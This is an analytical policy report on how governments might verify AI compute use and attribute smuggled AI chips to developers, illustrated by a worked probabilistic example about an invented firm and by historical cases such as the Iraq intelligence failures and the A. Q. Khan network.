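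Verifying the declared work is harder than counting hours. An inspector could repeat part of a training run and compare the results, but both sides would need a data centre they trusted not to leak the model. Power readings alone probably can't distinguish between kinds of work when the operator is trying to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between groups of chips is more promising. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The group could answer users' questions, which requires sending little more than text, but it couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data needed for training across many groups.

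| Method | What it could show | How mature it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Who rents the chips | In use | Front companies |
| Usage records | Which account used the chips, and when | In use for billing | Operators can alter them |
| Bandwidth limits | That groups of chips could not join a large training run | Probably needs small changes to existing technology | Inspectors need physical access |
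| Repeating part of the work | Whether a declared training run is genuine | Research | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Research, but could fit some existing chips | Nobody has fully tested the devices |
| Records made by the chip itself | Detailed traces of what it computed | Some parts exist; the whole does not | Older chips may need replacing |
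| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Almost anything that staff know | Available now | Staff may be loyal or afraid |

The technical methods in the last few rows are not ready to support an accusation. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still judged that cheats could probably get round both on-chip and external devices until researchers made substantial progress. But that paper considered opponents as capable as a state. A cloud company in Johor that wants to keep its American licence would be easier to supervise, because it has a business to lose.

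Even reliable workload verification wouldn't necessarily identify a developer. It could show that somebody trained a large model in Johor in August. Linking that model to Lantern would still require a customer record or a match between the trained weights and a model Lantern later published.

### Tracking chips or finding buildings

These methods all start with chips or data centres that inspectors know about. To find a hidden data centre, an investigator might look for a new building and its cooling equipment in satellite images, for waste heat in infrared images, or for a sudden rise in electricity use.

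Large clusters are easier to detect than small ones. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts with cooling, which requires large power connections that are hard to conceal. Lantern's 800 would draw about 1.2 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Developers can also spread one training run across many small data centres, which makes detection harder.

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Following the chips from the factory is therefore easier than searching a country for the buildings that house them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images and open-source information as supplements to stronger methods. It gives national intelligence agencies a larger role, since an intercepted message or a source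 inside the company may reveal a site that looks ordinary from above.

Tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory. It would do little to find the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates are already in China, most of them made before anyone required location checks. Investigators still need informants, documents and perhaps satellite images to find them.

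Images are also harder to interpret under export controls than under a treaty. If countries had agreed to declare their large data centres, an undeclared one would itself be a breach. China has made no such promise to the United States, and it has many lawful data centres full of Huawei chips or older Nvidia ones. An American official, for example, attributed a cluster in Inner Mongolia to DeepSeek. If Will DePue's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells is right, the chips would draw perhaps 4 or 5 megawatts with cooling. A satellite could confirm that a suitable building exists, but the image would look much the same if all the chips inside were made by Huawei.

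## Would sharing and verification together change who can be named?

Inspections and location checks mainly show whether chips have moved. Shared records and intelligence can also show who paid for them and who knew about the move. With both, a government could probably name more developers than it can now, but it would still struggle to prove what their leaders had approved.

### One case, four sets of evidence

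Suppose a Thai company buys 250 servers containing 2,000 H100s and declares that they will stay in Bangkok. Investigators suspect the servers went to Osprey, an invented AI developer in Shanghai. An analyst with only shipping papers and a broker's tip estimates the probability of each link in the attribution chain, assuming the earlier links are true: 0.95 that somebody diverted the servers, 0.6 that they reached Osprey, 0.8 that its staff knew they were smuggled, and 0.5 that its leaders approved. All these numbers are illustrative.

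If the first three links are enough to make Osprey responsible, the probability that it is responsible is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46. Multiplying by 0.5 gives a probability of about 0.23 that its leaders are responsible.

Inspectors then visit Bangkok without warning. They find empty racks and a visitors' book listing two Osprey engineers, so the probability of diversion rises to 0.99 and that of receipt to 0.7. Alternatively, a Singaporean bank shows that a company linked to Osprey paid for the servers, and a foreign agency passes on messages in which Osprey's buyers discuss false labels. This evidence raises the probabilities of receipt and staff knowledge to 0.9 each. The finance chief signed the payment, so the probability of approval rises to 0.6.

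| Evidence | Diverted | Reached Osprey | Staff knew | Leaders approved | Osprey responsible | Leaders responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and tip only | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 46% | 23% |
| Plus verification | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 55% | 28% |
| Plus sharing | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 77% | 46% |
| Plus both | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80% | 48% |

Sharing and verification together turn a case against Osprey that was slightly too weak for a civil penalty into a fairly strong one. They roughly double the strength of the case against its leaders, but it still falls short of "more likely than not".

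Some of these results follow only from the chosen inputs. Sharing does better than verification because the example assumes that sharing raises the figure for receipt to 0.9. If the inspectors had found delivery records good enough to raise it that far, verification alone would have given 71 per cent for Osprey. The 48 per cent for Osprey's leaders is just as sensitive to the inputs, since it would exceed 50 per cent if the approval figure were 0.63 instead of 0.6.

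Whatever the inputs, the figure for the leaders can never exceed the figure for the company, and proving diversion adds little when diversion was already likely. Complete certainty about diversion would raise Osprey's figure only from 46 to 48 per cent. If the analyst had started with a 0.5 chance of diversion, the empty racks would have doubled Osprey's figure, from 24 to 48 per cent. Inspections are therefore most useful early, when nobody knows whether the chips have left.

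The table also includes only evidence that counts against Osprey. If the inspectors had found all 250 servers running in Bangkok, the chance of diversion might have fallen to 0.05 and Osprey's figure to about 2 per cent.

### What one intercepted order would add

Suppose an agency intercepts a message in which Osprey's chief executive tells staff to buy the smuggled servers. If the message is genuine and clear, the probability of approval might rise to 0.95. The message, combined with the evidence in the last row, would raise the leaders' figure from 48 to 76 per cent, a bigger gain than verification and sharing produced together.

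If the papers and the tip were the only evidence for the other links, the same message would put the leaders' figure at 43 per cent. That is too low, because an order to buy the servers is also evidence that staff knew about them and that Osprey received them. If it raised the probability of receipt to 0.8 and of staff knowledge to 0.95, the leaders' figure would be about 69 per cent.

A vaguer message, such as "get the chips, whatever it takes", might raise approval only to 0.7, which gives 56 per cent even with all the other evidence. Governments can schedule an inspection, but they can't plan on getting such a message, because a careful chief executive will give the order in person.

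### Two reports from one source

The gains from sharing are easy to overstate because, as in the Lantern case, several governments may be repeating what one informant told them. Suppose a foreign service reports that a broker saw the servers at Osprey, which raises the chance that Osprey received them from 60 to 90 per cent. If a second service reports the same thing from a separate, equally reliable source, the chance should rise to 98 per cent, but if it spoke to the same broker, the chance should stay at 90.

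The analyst usually doesn't know whether the second service has a separate source or is just repeating the broker. Suppose the chance of each is even, and a separate source would report the delivery 60 per cent of the time if it happened and 10 per cent if it did not. A repeated report would arrive whether or not the delivery happened. Overall, the second report then has an 80 per cent chance of arriving if the delivery happened and 55 per cent if it did not, so it multiplies the odds by only about 1.45. This raises the probability from 90 to 93 per cent, so the even chance of a shared source removes most of the gain that a separate source would give.

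American agencies faced this problem with the supposed uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. The CIA circulated a report of the deal in October 2001 and another in February 2002, the second of which gave "verbatim text" of the agreement. Both reports came from the same foreign service, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, so the extra detail was not independent confirmation. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, argued that French, Italian and American reports of a sale were all based on the same forged papers.

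Britain maintained that its own information was separate. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that several sources had said Iraqi officials visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium, and that Britain had not seen the forgeries when it made its assessment. The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), an edited version of the review, gives this as the reason the forgeries did not undermine the British judgement. But a government that has not seen a forged document may still rely on someone who has, and outsiders can't check whether that happened.

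Butler also rejected the idea that intelligence from a single source is always suspect. A well-placed informant may be right when nobody else knows anything. The danger is forgetting that there is only one source. An official inquiry found that the American judgement in 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons rested "almost exclusively" on the defector known as Curveball. He was also the main source for two separate claims that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, made to the United Nations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

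One informant can also support several links of a chain. If the broker says that Osprey received the servers and that its chief executive approved, an analyst who is 80 per cent sure of each claim should not multiply 0.8 by 0.8 to get the probability that both are true. If the broker is right about the delivery, he is more likely to be honest about the approval. But if he invented one claim, he may well have invented both, and the cases against Osprey and its leaders would both fail.

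Two governments could reduce double counting without naming their informants. Each could let one trusted official compare its sources with the other's and tell the analysts only whether two reports overlap.

### The A. Q. Khan network

The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and then sold the technology abroad. Iran and Libya have admitted dealing with his network, but North Korea denies it. The case is a useful test because investigators had both shared intelligence and physical checks.

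American and British intelligence had followed Khan for years and had informants inside his network. On 4 October 2003 a German-flagged ship, the BBC China, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. The CIA and MI6 had jointly arranged to seize cargo from the ship, according to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*. Officials reportedly gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. The five containers held thousands of centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory, bound for Libya.

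*AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that the seizure let the United States and Britain show what they knew without compromising some of their sources. This is probably the best argument for combining the two methods. Secret intelligence led officials to the right containers, and they could then show other governments the contents instead of the intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that the seizure also led to a police raid on a supplier in Johannesburg.

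Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and gave IAEA inspectors unrestricted access. They examined equipment, took environmental samples, checked payment and shipping papers, and interviewed Libyan scientists and members of the network. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists 13 countries from which companies or other bodies had supplied Libya through the network.

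Information from outside Libya corrected what Libya had told the inspectors. Libya first dated its dealings with Khan to 1995. After members of his network gave the agency a different account, Libya provided a new timeline in which contact began about a decade earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

The agency also used two grades of finding. It called Libya's statements "consistent" with its findings when other evidence supported them, and "not inconsistent" when it had too little information to confirm them but nothing credible against them. Officials who accuse chip buyers could usefully make the same distinction, because readers can easily mistake an uncontradicted claim for a confirmed one.

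Prosecutors made some progress against the suppliers. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a Norwegian defence study, counted about 15 people charged in eight countries, with sentences from fines to seven years in prison. Pakistan questioned around 20 people and prosecuted none. It also refused to let foreign investigators interview Khan, but accepted written questions from the IAEA.

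The role of Pakistan's leaders is still disputed. In February 2004 Khan said on television that no government official had authorised his sales, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. In July 2008 Khan said that the army had "complete knowledge" of a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, and that it must have gone with Musharraf's consent. Musharraf's spokesman called this "all lies", according to CBS News' *Khan*. The general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal also denied that the army or Musharraf was involved, AFP reported.

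Neither of Khan's accounts is reliable. He gave the first soon after his arrest, and later said that friends had persuaded him to take sole responsibility in return for a promise of freedom. He gave the second when he was angry that nobody had kept the promise. His claim that Musharraf consented is also an inference.

The other evidence is mostly circumstantial. Khan could use cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect his goods. Breivik and Toft think it implausible that nobody powerful knew. A 2007 dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies called the Libyan sales "almost exclusively private business transactions, beyond state control", but found that past governments' knowledge of Khan's dealings "remains open to debate". Its lead author told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that Aslam Beg, a former army chief, had "encouraged" the network's sales. Beg has denied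 ever controlling Khan. These views may be compatible, since officers could have known about sales to Iran without knowing about later ones to Libya.

The Libyan case fits the pattern in the Osprey table, with good evidence about suppliers and weak evidence about leaders, but it can't confirm the table's numbers. It is also a favourable example. Libya opened its sites and files, which China is unlikely to do, and Butler admitted choosing the cases he praised partly because intelligence had helped expose them.

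### How buyers might adapt

Better evidence would also change how buyers behave. Khan's network kept some orders just below the quantities that triggered controls and divided the work among factories where probably only a few people knew what the parts were for. Chinese AI companies have also exploited gaps in the rules. Before BIS issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries in May 2026, such subsidiaries had probably bought hundreds of thousands of chips, according to one anonymous source cited in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026). BIS maintains that these purchases always needed licences.

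Splitting an order makes each loss smaller. Suppose Osprey orders 2,000 chips in a single shipment, and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of catching it. Its expected loss is 600 chips. If it instead orders 20 lots of 100 through separate brokers, and inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of catching each lot, its expected loss falls to 100 chips. The chance that inspectors catch at least one lot rises to 64 per cent, but each case would look like a small broker acting alone. Governments would have to compare their files to find that the lots had the same buyer.

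Renting weakens verification even more, because the servers stay where their owner declared them. Shared contracts and bank records would matter more than inspections, especially if Osprey split its rentals among unconnected operators to stay below the licensing threshold.

If a developer switches to Chinese chips, investigators have no illicit acquisition to attribute. That is a success for the controls if the Chinese chips are slower or scarcer, but less of one if the extra sales help Chinese chipmakers catch up. Many developers evidently still prefer Nvidia's chips, since demand for them in China remains very high, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

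Buyers can also apply for a licence. The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data reported in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Lawful supply on this scale reduces the need to smuggle but makes smuggled chips of the same type easier to pass off as lawful.

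### Naming without a penalty

A developer has little reason to fear being named if nothing follows. Suppose smuggling is worth $40 million to Osprey and a place on the Entity List would cost it $250 million. If investigators have a 30 per cent chance of being able to name it, and the government acts on 20 per cent of such findings, the expected cost is:

0.3 × 0.2 × $250 million = $15 million

Doubling the chance of being named from 30 to 60 per cent raises the expected penalty to $30 million, so smuggling still pays. Leaving that chance at 30 per cent but acting on 60 per cent of findings raises the expected penalty to $45 million, and smuggling no longer pays. The figures are invented, but better attribution can't deter anyone if findings almost never lead to a penalty.

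Most known penalties have fallen on suppliers. In January 2026, BIS fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million after its Chinese affiliate arranged deliveries to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker (Mondaq, *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC*, 2026). SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020. In the $300 million California case, prosecutors allege that the buyers included the Chinese government, but the charges they announced are against the seller, Greg Lui.

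Commerce listed Megaspeed and a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba in November 2026. Other departments had supported listing Megaspeed for months, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). By contrast, the government was reportedly holding off on listing DeepSeek in June.

Governments may also put other goals ahead of acting on what they know. American intelligence tracked Khan's activities for over two decades, but the government made little attempt to break up his network, according to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*. Within weeks of his confession, Washington designated Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally" because it wanted help against terrorism. The association's *Closing Pandora's Box* criticised this as tacitly condoning what had happened.

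Exposure still had some effect. Pakistan detained Khan after Powell warned Musharraf that the United States was about to go public, and the threat from the network subsided. Naming Osprey could lead banks, server makers and data centres to refuse to deal with it, even if no government punished it. Osprey might buy under another name, but it would have to find new suppliers and persuade them to take the risk.

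The threat of being added to the Entity List may also be stronger than it was. A Chinese developer that now hopes for a licence to buy H200s has much more to lose than when it could not lawfully buy advanced chips and had little to lose from a listing, provided the US government is willing to give up the sale.
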